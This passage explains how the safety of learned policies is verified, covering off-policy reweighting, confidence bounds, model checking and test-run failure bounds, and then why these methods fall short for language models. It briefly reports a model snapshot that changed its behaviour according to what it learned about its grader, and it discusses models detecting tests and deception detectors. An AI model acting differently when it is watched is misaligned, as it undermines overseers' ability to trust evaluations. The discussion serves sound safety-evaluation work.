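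(new policy's probability of the action) / (old policy's probability of the action)

for all the actions taken, and multiplies the run's return by the result. Suppose a task has a single move, and the old policy goes right 10% of the time while the new one does so 90% of the time. Each run that went right then counts nine times, and each run that went left counts one ninth of a time. On average, the weighted returns equal the new policy's expected return.

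*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the usual rule for accepting a policy. The designer trains candidates on one part of the data and evaluates them on the rest. For each candidate, a program calculates

lower bound = estimated return − C × standard error,

where C sets the level of confidence. The candidate with the highest lower bound replaces the old policy only if that bound is above the old policy's return.

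Suppose the old policy completes 90% of its errands, and the estimate for a candidate is 93%. With C = 1.645, which corresponds to 95% confidence, a standard error of 1 percentage point gives a lower bound of 91.4%, and the designer accepts the candidate. With a standard error of 2 points, the bound is 89.7%, and the designer keeps the old policy.

Long runs make the standard error hard to control. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 actions in a run, that run gets a weight of about a million. A few such runs can dominate the estimate, and a sample with none of them may be misleading. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) lists three ways to calculate the bound: a concentration inequality, Student's t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the data. The t-test assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed, which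 may be false for such weights. Thomas and colleagues therefore called policies that pass it only "semi-safe".

In tests on Mountain Car, a standard control problem, plain reweighting rarely accepted a policy that differed much from the old one, even though most of the candidates were better. The doubly robust method, which also uses estimated values to reduce the noise, achieved larger improvements at a similar level of safety. With a smaller C, the methods accepted more policies but were less safe.

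*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the same idea to safety, scored separately, so that with high confidence each new policy is at least as safe as the one before. The guarantee is relative to the old policy, so if that policy causes an accident on 2% of its runs, a new one with the same accident rate can pass.

### When the assumptions fail

The methods differ in what they prove and what they assume:

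| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | The policy's satisfaction probability, up to a small numerical error | A correct finite model and a policy without hidden memory | 40,960 states in 22 minutes |
| Supermartingale certificate | A success probability of at least ρ, with no time limit | Correct equations for the system and its noise | ρ of 99.9999% |
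| Control barrier function | Controls exist that keep the system safe forever | Correct equations and no noise | Networks with up to three hidden layers, in 2 seconds to 36 minutes |
| Test runs without failure | A failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | Independent runs that resemble real use | A policy of any size, with 3,000 runs for 0.1% |
| High-confidence comparison | A new policy no worse than the old one, with the chosen confidence | Runs that resemble real use, and known action probabilities for both policies | Small control problems such as Mountain Car |

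A property proved for a model may not hold in a slightly different environment. Gross took six taxi networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked them on three jobs. Four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0. Those two made their mistakes in states that occur only after the second job, which the original check did not cover.

If the designer is unsure of the probabilities, a model checker can work with ranges. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains that Storm supports such models. Suppose the risk of falling on the short way from the hall is between 0.05 and 0.2, and the probability of reaching the office that way is still 0.5. The trained policy's success probability is then between 0.846 and 0.957, and the designer can rely on the lower figure. A range does not help if the model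 leaves out a transition, such as one to a second stairwell.

Test runs need no model, but they have to resemble real use. Suppose a delivery robot's camera does not work in the dark, and a designer tests the robot 3,000 times in daylight without a failure. If 1% of its real errands take place in the dark, it fails on about 1% of its errands, ten times the 0.1% limit that the tests appeared to support.

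The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs take place in ten buildings, and the policy either always works in a building or always fails there, the designer has effectively made ten observations. The policy could then fail in as many as 26% of buildings.

Finally, test runs are limited in length. A robot that stops working when an internal counter overflows at step 10,000 can pass any number of 1,000-step tests. Model checking and certificates can cover runs of unlimited length, provided the model includes the counter.

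### Language models

These exhaustive methods cannot be applied to a general-purpose language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), a prompt of just ten tokens can take 10⁵⁰ forms. The model's environment also includes its users and the software it operates, and nobody has a transition function for these. Developers can verify a narrow system around the model, such as a permission check, but they depend on tests to check the model's own behaviour.

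Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how consistently 18 models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one original prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Each model answered every prompt six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated the average accuracy on a single try and the probability of getting 16 answers right in a row, four for each prompt in a family:

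| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The chance that all 16 answers are correct averages 85.8%. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, it would be about 61%. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on certain prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right. Asking the same question 3,000 times would therefore reveal little about a model's failure rate on other questions.

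Success on one prompt is also weak evidence about a similar one. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four prompts. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers out of 108, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three prompts combined. A verifier for a small controller can use a Lipschitz constant to extend a result from one point to a whole cell. Nobody has a comparable limit on how much rewording a question can change a language model's correctness.

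The researchers chose prompts on which at least one model had already failed, so these scores don't estimate failure rates in everyday use. Human testers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly. The results show that a model can score high on single tries and much lower on consistency. But to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1% in a particular use, a developer still needs the model to complete about 3,000 independent tasks from that use, all correctly.

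The developer must also test the model with the settings that customers will use. GPT-6.2 Astra's probability of 16 correct answers fell from 92.4% to 74.3% at its lowest reasoning effort. A test at high effort is therefore weak evidence about a cheaper version of the same service.

Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 runs with no recorded failure support a bound on the failure rate no tighter than 0.2%. The model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The late snapshot of o3 changed its behaviour according to what it had learned about its grader, so a developer cannot assume that a model will behave in use as it did in tests.

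A comparison with the previous model is often more practical than an absolute bound, but it also needs enough data. Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.3 percentage points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on 16 correct answers, even though Carbon is the flagship model. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so we can't tell from the scores alone which model is more consistent.

### What interpretability can add

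Interpretability research examines a network's internal calculations as well as its outputs, and in a very small network it can describe those calculations exactly. Gross's language models built policies out of simple rules, such as a pair of neurons whose combined output is 1 if the fuel is at or above some level and 0 otherwise. Gross suggests switching off the neurons that implement a rule and running the model checker again. If the taxi then violates its fuel requirement, the policy needs those neurons to meet it.

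For a large language model, researchers can do only the first half of this. They can find an internal feature that is active when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes on a set of prompts. This can show that the feature affects behaviour on those prompts and can reveal a problem that ordinary tests missed, but no model checker can confirm the result for all other prompts.

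Developers also cannot currently use interpretability to prove that a harmful tendency is absent. They would need an account of everything in the network that could produce the behaviour, and no such account exists for a large language model. A detector that finds no sign of deception may have missed a form absent from its training examples. Developers can measure the detector's error rate on known cases, but this is again a statistical estimate, and it applies to new cases only if they resemble the known ones.
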